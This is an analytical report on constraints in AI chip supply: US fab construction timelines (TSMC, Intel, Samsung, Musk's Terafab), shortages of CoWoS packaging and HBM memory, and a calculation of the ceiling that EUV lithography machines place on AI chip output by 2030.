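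Intel's first Ohio fab was supposed to open in 2025. Intel later told the state to expect 2027, and in February 2025 it moved the date again, to 2030 or 2031, with the second fab to follow in 2032. At the time of that announcement, crews had been working for more than two years and had only just finished the basement level. They installed the first major roof truss in October 2026. If Intel keeps to its current schedule, the first fab will take about eight or nine years from ground-breaking.

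Intel said in 2025 that it would build more slowly in Ohio to control its spending but could speed up if customers wanted the capacity. It does not blame permits for the delay. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive that year, said the company had invested too much too soon. New Albany's mayor gives the same reason as Intel in WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), saying the company has been open about its need to line up customers. Intel had spent more than $5 billion of a planned $28 billion on the site by the end of 2025.

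Intel's Arizona campus is a closer comparison, because the company broke ground on two fabs there in 2021, Fab 52 and Fab 62, under the same state and county rules. Fab 52 now makes chips on Intel's newest process, 18A, which entered high-volume manufacturing in 2025. Fab 62 is still receiving equipment, and Intel expects it to start by the end of 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. Demand can explain this gap of about three years between neighbouring fabs more easily than permits or local labour can, because most of the revenue of Intel's manufacturing division still comes from Intel itself.

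### Samsung in Taylor

Samsung broke ground on its fab in Taylor, Texas, in late 2022 and held a ceremony for the arrival of its machines in April 2026. The Korea Herald's *Samsung's Taylor fab nears production as Tesla adds third chip order* reports a delay of nearly two years and a project cost of $37 billion. In early December 2026, Samsung still planned to start the fab by the end of the year and reach full-scale production in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. Full-scale production would then begin a little over four years after ground-breaking, with about three and a half of those years spent before the machines arrived.

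The evidence that Samsung lacked customers is circumstantial but fairly strong. In July 2025 Tesla signed a contract with Samsung for about $16.5 billion of chips, and the equipment ceremony followed nine months later. Korean reports estimate that Samsung's foundry division had been losing about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) a quarter since 2022. A division losing that much has little reason to equip a fab before it has orders for chips.

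Samsung's manufacturing problems probably made those orders harder to win. Industry estimates in April 2026 put the yield of its 2 nm process at 50% to 60%, against 80% to 90% for TSMC. Kim reports in *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production* that Samsung's foundry business was still losing money in mid-2026, and that investors expected it to improve once Tesla's chips shipped in volume. Tesla's contract gave Samsung a reason to equip the building, but output will be limited until the yield rises.

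### How much of the gap is left

TSMC's fourth Arizona fab is further evidence that permits are not the main cause. Wei said in mid-January 2026 that TSMC was applying for a permit to build the fab, and it broke ground in March. A builder on a new site would probably wait longer, because this fab is on an established campus and TSMC may have begun the paperwork earlier. Permits may also have stopped other projects before companies announced them, and those projects would not appear in these schedules.

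TSMC no longer lacks customers. At the December ceremony, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked him for more. The third Arizona fab is therefore the best available test of how fast a company can build in the United States when it wants to. Its estimated lead time of 36 to 40 months is about eight months longer than the middle of the Taiwanese range, close to the nine-month gap in VerWey's data for the 2010s.

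That gap is much smaller than Exyte's 19 months, partly because Exyte also counts permits and design. The estimate depends on a fab that has not yet received its machines, and another year of delay would more than double the gap. Still, two different methods give similar results, both suggesting that an American fab with customers waiting takes less than a year longer to build than a Taiwanese one. American crews' shorter hours and lesser experience building fabs could explain a difference of that size.

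### What an American fab costs

TSMC is also considering a fab in Brazos County, Texas. Its application for a tax break there budgets $8.6 billion for buildings and other property and $14.0 billion for tools and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

Exyte's two-to-one cost ratio applies only to the first of these amounts. If the same buildings cost $4.3 billion in Taiwan and the machines cost the same in both countries, the whole project would cost $18.3 billion in Taiwan and almost a quarter more in the United States. This is a rough calculation from one builder's ratio and one company's budget, and the budget may be too low. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single 2 nm fab producing about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion.

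The calculation also leaves out the cost of running and supplying the fab. VerWey reports that a Taiwanese maker of specialty gases told American officials that a factory would cost it five to six times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Suppliers pass at least some of these costs on to the fab. Despite these costs, Chen reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab already contributes to the company's profits, although it does so with the help of subsidies.

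TSMC's plan for Texas is slower than its plans for Phoenix. Construction would begin in 2027, most of the spending on tools would come in 2030, and commercial operations would start in 2031. TSMC has not committed to this plan, and it has told local officials that its decision will depend partly on a property-tax abatement. It may have chosen a cautious schedule because it wants the tax break, but allowing about four years from ground-breaking to operations suggests that it does not expect to match its Phoenix pace on a site where it has no fabs.

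### Terafab and TSMC's talks with Musk

Intel and Samsung had fabs under construction but too few customers. Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX want their own fab, Terafab, in Grimes County, next to Brazos County, to make chips for cars, robots and data centres in space. Unlike Intel and Samsung, they could fill a large fab with their own orders, but neither company has ever manufactured advanced chips.

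Terafab's first phase would cost $16.8 billion and employ at least 3,000 people, and all phases together could cost up to $119 billion, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*. Most fabs make either logic or memory chips, but Terafab would make both, and also package and test them.

Sources disagree about whether construction of SpaceX's TeraFab in Grimes County has begun. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that the data firm Dodge Construction Network counted the first phase as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October 2026. In early December, the local journalist Graves reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) that the permits were still under review and that, despite the headline, county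 officials said crews had not yet broken ground. The permit filings schedule construction from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028.

If the building is finished on time and the tools take up to another year to install and qualify, Terafab could ship its first chips in late 2029. Wei estimates that the ramp takes one to two years, so Terafab would reach full output in 2030 or 2031. That schedule would be demanding even for an experienced chipmaker. Musk's companies would also have to develop a manufacturing process or get one from someone else, and Wei estimates that a new node takes five to seven years.

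Terafab's schedule therefore depends more on the role of established chipmakers than on its permits. Intel has said that it will take part but not what it will do. On 15 October 2026, TSMC confirmed for the first time that it was in talks about the project, according to Chen's *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that Wei insisted TSMC would have to run the fab. Musk has since said that his own companies will build and operate it, though he left open the possibility of TSMC leasing part of the site.

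Who runs the fab affects who would control the chips. If TSMC runs it, Musk's companies will remain customers of a Taiwanese foundry, though the factory will be in the United States. If Musk's companies run it themselves, they, including the AI developer xAI, will own part of their chip supply, and the US government will be able to regulate that supply without going through a foreign company. Musk would then depend on his own engineers, and perhaps Intel's, to achieve the yields that Samsung is still struggling to reach.

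## Packaging and memory: the parts of an AI chip that ran short from 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, shortages of packaging and memory limited AI accelerator output more than a shortage of logic fabs did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. These companies could outbid other buyers for logic wafers, but hardly anyone outside AI was buying CoWoS or HBM, so they had to wait for suppliers to expand production of both.

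### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Chip designers don't publish how much of each component they use, so Epoch AI estimates it from their sales. It uses revenue to estimate how many chips of each type a company sold in a quarter, then adds chips that were still in stock and chips that export controls had made unsellable. Since manufacturers use the components weeks before a chip is sold, Epoch shifts the count earlier by about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and memory. It then multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each component per chip, allows for defective parts, and divides by the world's total supply of that component.

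Total supply is also an estimate. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, the total is about 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments at 385,000. For HBM, Epoch uses the memory maker Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth in between.

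Epoch's detailed methodology gives slightly different figures for 2025: 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The logic figures differ mostly because the 12% figure assumes a 16-week lag. Its denominator is therefore an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2–3.5 million wafers, against about 3.8 million in the methodology. Both versions imply that the four companies used roughly 400,000 logic wafers.

Epoch AI's annual figures, which it trusts more than its quarterly ones, agree well with most outside estimates. For example, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch estimated 187,000. Some of this agreement is not fully independent, because the website SemiWiki supplied both capacity figures for the model and market shares used to check it. Even so, no plausible error could explain the gap between 12% and about 90%.

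AI companies would buy most of the world's HBM even if there were too much of it, because few other products use it, so their high share doesn't prove a shortage. Changes over time and statements from suppliers are better evidence of one.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

CoWoS was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch estimates that the four designers used 98% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and TSMC said repeatedly that it had sold out. Their share then fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. The table shows the analysts' capacity figures that Epoch uses, with growth calculated from the midpoint of each range.

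| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 160% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | about 43% |

The four designers' share of HBM, by contrast, rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the last quarter of 2025, by which time SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Chinese companies were also large buyers in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. The controls left more HBM for American designers, but their new chips needed far more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than three times the H100's 80.

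Epoch's data stop there. Memory remained in short supply throughout 2026, but the evidence on packaging is mixed. Reuters still described packaging as a bottleneck in April. In October, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, called demand for CoWoS strong and said the company would ensure enough capacity.

### Taking capacity from other products

AI companies can afford to outbid other buyers of logic wafers because the wafers are a small part of what an accelerator costs to make. Epoch estimates that the four designers' components cost $52.1 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for 60% and logic for 13%. A 50% rise in wafer prices would have raised the total by about 7%.

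Memory makers can also shift production towards AI. HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM. This raises prices for consumers. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, the research firm Gartner projected in February 2026 that prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by 130% by the end of the year. It expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4% and smartphone shipments by 8.4%. Making fewer phones and PCs takes fewer processors, so the memory shortage may free some logic wafers for AI.

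This kind of growth doesn't require new logic fabs, but it can't continue for long. AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU already use 3 nm wafers, and Nvidia's Rubin adds much more demand for them. In 2025 Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. Nvidia has since become TSMC's largest customer.

In late 2025, the world was making 3 nm wafers at a rate of about 1.8 million a year. By a rough calculation from Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for the main processors in about 32 gigawatts of Rubin chips, if none went to phones or PCs. If Nvidia takes 70% or more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, it will already have used most of the room for AI chips to take wafers from other products.

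AI companies seem to have mainly been taking new capacity, rather than supply that phone makers already had. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* reports that smartphone chips brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 68% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators. Smartphone revenue still grew by 10% from the previous quarter, though new phone models and higher prices may explain some of that.

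Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and 张 reports that the company is developing versions with 14 times that area. A wafer would yield only about a third as many of the larger packages, so CoWoS capacity counted in wafers is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Computing power per wafer need not fall, because each larger package would hold more processors and memory.

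### How long new plants take

Memory production is harder to expand than packaging. Memory makers lack finished cleanroom space for more machines, and money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. SK Hynix could also pay for much more itself. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice the minimum it planned to spend on capacity in the whole year.

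In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, SK Group, said the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand. He said it takes "at least four to five years" to secure more (TweakTown, *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030*).

The table compares his estimate with the lead times of packaging plants and logic fabs. Micron's dates come from *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026), published by Voltgrid News, a small trade site. The dates for SK Hynix's plant in Cheongju, South Korea, come from Tom's Hardware, and those for its Indiana plant come from *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

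| Plant | Start | End point | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM packaging, Micron, Singapore | ground-breaking, January 2025 | first output, early 2027 | about 2 years |
| HBM packaging, SK Hynix, Cheongju | construction, April 2026 | completion, end of 2027 | about 20 months |
| HBM packaging, SK Hynix, Indiana | ground-breaking, August 2026 | volume production, third quarter of 2029 | about 3 years |
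| CoWoS packaging, TSMC, Arizona | construction under way by April 2026 | in operation before 2029 | about 32 months at most |
| Additional memory wafers, industry-wide | not stated | not stated | 4–5 years or more (Chey) |
| Logic fab, TSMC, Taiwan | ground-breaking | volume production | 2–3 years |
| Logic fab, TSMC, third in Arizona | ground-breaking, April 2025 | volume production | 36–40 months (estimate) |

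A new packaging plant is therefore not much faster to build than a logic fab in the same region. TSMC still nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, because it started from a small base and could add machines at several sites as space became ready. For example, archaeological finds delayed the first phase of its site in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, so TSMC went ahead with the second. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that crews were already installing machines in the second phase for production in 2026, a year before the first phase.

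Chey's figure of four to five years is not directly comparable with the others. He may be counting from the decision to build until full output, which would include planning and a production ramp-up of a year or more as well as construction. He also said that building takes equally long everywhere outside Korea but is faster in Korea because of its existing infrastructure. SK Hynix's schedules fit his claim that building is faster in Korea. The company allows about 20 months to complete the plant in Cheongju and 26 months to finish the cleanroom in Indiana.

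### When the memory shortage could end

Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, said in August 2026 that he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, The Korea Times reports. A month earlier, he had predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed SK Hynix's capacity even after 2030, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices*. In October, the company repeated its warning about 2030 and said long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

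Other forecasts cover a shorter period. The bank UBS expected the DRAM shortage to last until at least the second quarter of 2028, and Epoch wrote in May that the memory bottleneck should continue through 2027. Neither ruled out a longer shortage. SK Hynix has an interest in predicting one, because customers who expect scarcity accept higher prices and longer contracts. Investors are less certain. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were worth about half their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

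We can check Kwak's forecast against the company's expansion plans. SK Hynix intends to double its wafer capacity within five years, according to James, in *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*, and the South Korean government wants to do the same for the country's memory industry. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year. At that rate, supply would make up a 20% shortfall in under two years if demand stopped growing. But the shortage would last until the end of 2030 if demand for wafers grew by just 9–10% a year. The industry's HBM sales doubled in 2025, so Kwak's date is plausible unless AI companies cut their spending sharply.

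Growth will be less even than that, because new capacity arrives when buildings open. Micron's Singapore plant should start in early 2027, but it will package HBM and won't add DRAM wafers. Samsung's next large memory fab, P5 in Pyeongtaek, and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both due in 2028. SK Hynix's board has approved 35.2 trillion won for the second phase of its Korean fabs, as part of an investment plan that runs to 2031. Because so little new wafer capacity is due before 2028, Kwak's prediction of a particularly bad 2027 is easier to believe than his view of the years after 2030.

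### Arizona's wafers and Asia's packaging plants

TSMC still sends many of its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging. The flight adds little time to a packaging process that takes about eight weeks, so the dependence on Taiwan matters more than the delay. If packaging in Taiwan stopped, AI processors from the Arizona fab would remain unfinished, however many wafers it produced. The US government can regulate the Arizona fab, but it can't yet get a complete Nvidia accelerator from it without relying on Taiwan.

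Chips sent back to the United States after packaging may also face a tariff of at least 15%, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*, which doesn't name a source.

The American packaging company Amkor has the earliest target date for a packaging plant in Arizona. It plans to finish the building by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*. TSMC plans to have its own CoWoS packaging there before 2029. It announced its permit application in January 2026 and had started construction by April, as 정 reports in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) had put the start of construction later, in the second half of 2026, but the production target has hardly changed.

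In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. It is unclear how much this will help with AI accelerators. The companies' October 2024 memorandum included CoWoS, according to The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US*. But 聯合新聞網 reports that Amkor will mainly handle a different packaging method, which Apple uses, and help with the last stage of CoWoS, which mounts the joined chips on a base. If so, the step that joins processor and memory will stay in Asia until TSMC's own plant opens, probably in 2028.

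TSMC's packaging plans in Arizona have also grown more slowly than its fab plans. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 facilities, which matches ten fabs plus the two packaging plants already planned, so the July 2026 expansion apparently added only fabs. Unless those two plants are very large or Amkor adds a lot of capacity, some Arizona wafers will still go to Asia for packaging in the 2030s.

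Memory will create another dependence, on a steady supply of DRAM wafers from South Korean fabs. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will turn these wafers into HBM, as 황 (2026) reports in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*. SK Hynix had already delayed the start of production there from the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029. Micron, the only large American memory maker, plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035. It had 21% of the HBM market in the first quarter of 2026, and the two Korean companies had the other 79%.

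## Lithography machines and the ceiling on chip output in 2030

In March 2026 Patel predicted that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI chips would move from memory and packaging to EUV lithography machines. An EUV machine prints one layer of a pattern across a whole wafer in each pass, which is called an exposure. The number of exposures the world's machines can make in a year therefore caps the number of advanced wafers. Patel put this ceiling at about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030, roughly ten times the capacity he expected American data centres to add in 2026.

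### From exposures to gigawatts

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the main processors in one gigawatt of Rubin chips | 55,000 wafers at 3 nm × 20 | 1.1 million |
| Exposures for the other chips | 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory | about 0.9 million |
| Exposures one machine makes in a year | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | about 590,000 |
| Machines needed for one gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, rounded up to 3.5 |
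| Machines in 2030 | 250–300 in early 2026, plus about 430 | about 700 |
| Ceiling | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

Patel gives only the total of 2 million exposures, so the second row is that total minus the exposures for the main processors. If a 5 nm wafer needs no more exposures than a 3 nm wafer, memory accounts for at least 780,000 exposures, or about five per memory wafer. Memory makers therefore do around 40% of the EUV work for an AI accelerator, and they compete with TSMC for the same machines.

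The estimate of 430 new machines is based on the assumption that ASML ships 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, then gradually more until it reaches 100 in 2030. But a machine shipped in 2030 takes many months to install. If none of that year's machines contributes to output in 2030, the total falls to 600 machines and the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

The machines cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel puts 3.5 machines at $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of data centre capacity at about $50 billion. Recent prices are lower than he assumed. ASML earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. AI companies could easily pay for more machines if ASML could build them.

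The wafer counts are the hardest inputs to check because SemiAnalysis sells the data behind them.

### Sharing the machines, and speeding them up

The ceiling is 200 gigawatts only if all EUV capacity goes to AI chips, with none left for phones, PCs or ordinary servers, as Patel acknowledges. If half the machines make AI chips, the ceiling is 100 gigawatts.

TSMC's expansion plans give a second way to estimate the ceiling. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers worldwide. If that number grew by 25% a year, the rate TSMC expects for its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity combined, it would reach about 11.6 million in 2030. The two methods give similar results, but they aren't independent, because TSMC orders machines to match its plans. Both give 200 gigawatts only if nearly every advanced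 wafer goes to AI.

A shortage of memory could keep output below that level. The same 200 gigawatts would require 34 million memory wafers a year, and SK Hynix plans to expand its wafer capacity by only about 15% a year. But memory makers are trying to catch up. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* reports that ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for sales to makers of advanced logic.

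Machine speed could change the result more than any other input. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and says he is ignoring future improvements for simplicity. Futu's automated summary of ASML's first-quarter call, *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播*, gives 230 wafers an hour for one current model after an upgrade and 260 for its successor. The table shows the ceiling, rounded to the nearest ten gigawatts, for 700 machines at different average speeds.

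| Wafers an hour | Machines per gigawatt | All machines serve AI | Half serve AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | 210 GW | 100 GW |
| 100 | 2.5 | 280 GW | 140 GW |
| 150 | 1.7 | 410 GW | 210 GW |
| 230 | 1.1 | 630 GW | 320 GW |

The last row is almost certainly too high. Manufacturers rate their machines at a standard dose of light, and the finest patterns usually need more, which slows each exposure. Many of the machines in use in 2030 will also be old and slow.

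Actual wafer output supports a rate much closer to 75 wafers an hour than to 230. The 3.8 million logic wafers made in 2025 needed at most 76 million exposures, at 20 per wafer. Those exposures would occupy about half of the 250 to 300 machines then in place at 75 wafers an hour, leaving the rest for memory and development work, but only about a sixth at 230. Chipmakers with that much spare capacity would be unlikely to queue for more machines.

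Speeds are still likely to rise by 2030. Patel says ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's service business earned €3.29 billion in the third quarter, helped by strong demand for upgrades that make installed machines more productive. If these improvements raise the average to 100 wafers an hour and half the machines serve AI, the ceiling is about 140 gigawatts.

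The calculation also treats 2030's chips as if they were Rubin chips. Newer chips will use 2 nm or later processes, which may need more exposures per wafer but should allow more computing per watt. A ceiling in gigawatts therefore doesn't translate directly into a ceiling on computing power.

### What ASML plans to build

ASML has published its own plans since the interview. They cover its standard "low-NA" machines, which make up nearly all of its EUV output.

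| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 60 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | 80–100 | no figure | about 110, not yet decided |
| 2030 | about 100 | no figure | no figure |

The April figures come from a news report on SemiWiki. In July, ASML (2026) said it would add 30% to its capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates these increases into a capacity of 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and describes the second increase as very likely because ASML already has large orders for it.

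Patel's forecast was slightly too high for 2026 and probably too low for the years after 2027. ASML could reach his 2030 figure two years early. This has a limited effect on the ceiling because the machines already in place make up much of the total. If ASML builds 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world will have about 755 machines and the ceiling will be 215 gigawatts. If output instead keeps growing by 30% a year to 2030, the ceiling will be about 245 gigawatts.

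Even with these plans, ASML's supply in 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports his forecast and his statement that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML benefits when investors and customers expect scarcity, so bookings are stronger evidence than its forecasts. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that customers have already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. If machines are already short in 2027, the limit will have arrived earlier than Patel predicted.

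ASML fell short of an earlier target. It planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq, but shipped 48 in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*. Weak demand may explain part of the shortfall. ASML sold 17 machines in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year, so the current target looks realistic.

ASML also sells a few "High-NA" machines, which have larger optics that print finer patterns, so one exposure can replace several ordinary ones. Intel now uses them in volume production for some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML earlier planned to be able to build only 20 a year by 2027 or 2028, so these machines will probably not raise the ceiling on chip output much by 2030.

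### Why ASML cannot expand faster

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own chain of specialised suppliers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. Inside it, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times. The first two pulses spread and shape the droplet, and the third heats it until it gives off extreme ultraviolet light. A stage made in Connecticut carries the mask, while a second stage carries the wafer in the opposite direction. Patel says both accelerate at about 9 g. A chip's layers must line up to within about 3 nm, so each moving part usually must be accurate to within 1 nm.

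The fourth part, the optics, may be the hardest to produce in larger numbers. The German company Zeiss makes curved mirrors coated with many extremely thin layers, and a defect in any layer can spoil the image. By Patel's count, each machine has about 18 of these mirrors, so going from 65 machines to 110 would require Zeiss to raise its output from about 1,200 mirrors a year to 2,000. He guesses, without giving a source, that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and a new employee takes a long time to train. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, July 2026) described a shortage of optics that Zeiss was trying to relieve. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, but it can't replace that supplier with another.

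Caution also slowed the expansion. Chip equipment makers have lived through repeated booms and busts, and Patel argues that each company in the chain plans for a little less demand than its customers do. But by July, customers had started to make down payments on their orders, which gave ASML the confidence to expand, according to Morningstar.

The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is shortening its tests and moving cleanroom space from research to production. It can move the same space only once, and each further cut to testing will add less output, so further growth needs new buildings. Xinhua reports that ASML began work on a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. If construction takes two years or more, the campus won't add much output before 2029.

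A shortage of skilled staff could limit chip output well after 2030. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that this shortage makes it unlikely that chip production alone will allow more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the basic step of arithmetic in AI training. The 10³⁶ figure is about 25,000 times the most that all the AI chips produced by 2030 could do in a year, which a 2024 study by Epoch AI put at 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The staffing limit therefore makes only the fastest growth scenarios unlikely, and Negele and colleagues consider a large expansion of production plausible.

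### Making AI chips on older lines

Chipmakers can also make AI chips without EUV by using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines on 7 nm lines and printing the finest layers in several passes. Chinese fabs do this because export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. Patel's interviewer suggested that bringing these lines back for AI might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, performs 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip from the newer Blackwell generation performs a little over 1,000 trillion, but some of that gain came from design improvements that Nvidia could also use at 7 nm.

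Patel replied that this comparison leaves out most of the gap. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, but newer chips do most of their work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which take less computation. A new 7 nm design could use those formats too. The bigger problem is that a large model runs on many chips at once (the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one across 160), and data travels much more slowly between chips than within one.

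| Where the data moves | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| Within a chip | tens of terabytes a second or more |
| Between chips in a rack | 1 terabyte a second |
| Between racks | 0.1 terabytes a second |

Smaller transistors fit more computing onto each chip, so more of the data stays on the chip, where it moves fastest. A 7 nm system would have to split the same model across more chips and would lose speed whenever data moved between them.

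Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, so the roughly twentyfold gap between them on some models, Patel's main example, must come from design, memory and networking. That weakens the example, because engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. Huawei already joins two processors in one package to make up for its older process. Patel accepts this but points out that most packaging improvements also help 3 nm chips, so the older chips stay behind.

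Older lines also don't remove the need for EUV, because memory makers use it too. By the subtraction above, logic accounts for only about 60% of the exposures in a gigawatt of Rubin chips. A 7 nm accelerator with the same kind of memory would still need the other 40%, along with packaging. It would also use more electricity for the same work, so a gigawatt of such chips would do much less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Patel thinks companies desperate enough for computing power might turn to 7 nm anyway, but he doesn't expect it on a large scale.

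### Why the largest training runs can keep growing

Other forecasts seem to contradict a ceiling on chip output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by experts from many countries, finds that the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing at its current rate of about fivefold a year until about 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing. The finding rests on earlier analyses and doesn't include a new count of EUV machines.

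Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* made a detailed version of this argument in 2024. If training compute kept growing fourfold each year, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated that chip production would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, between four and five times as much as the trend required, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. At the low end, chip supply would stop the trend about half a year early. Epoch expected electricity to become the limit first, whereas Patel now expects chips to.

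Epoch based its estimate on planned growth in packaging and memory, and it projected wafer output from TSMC's spending. It was right that packaging and memory would run short before logic wafers, but it assumed that leading-edge wafer output would rise by only 5–20% a year and that data centre chips would use about a fifth of it. TSMC now plans faster growth, and Nvidia alone could take most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027. Both changes leave more chips for training than Epoch assumed.

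Patel's ceiling is compatible with these forecasts because it applies to all AI chips, and even the largest training run uses only a small share of them. Epoch AI estimated that its 2030 run would need about 6 gigawatts. A later Epoch projection, described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, put the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 at 9 gigawatts and 2 million chips. Either would use less than a tenth of one year's output, even if only half the EUV machines were used for AI chips.

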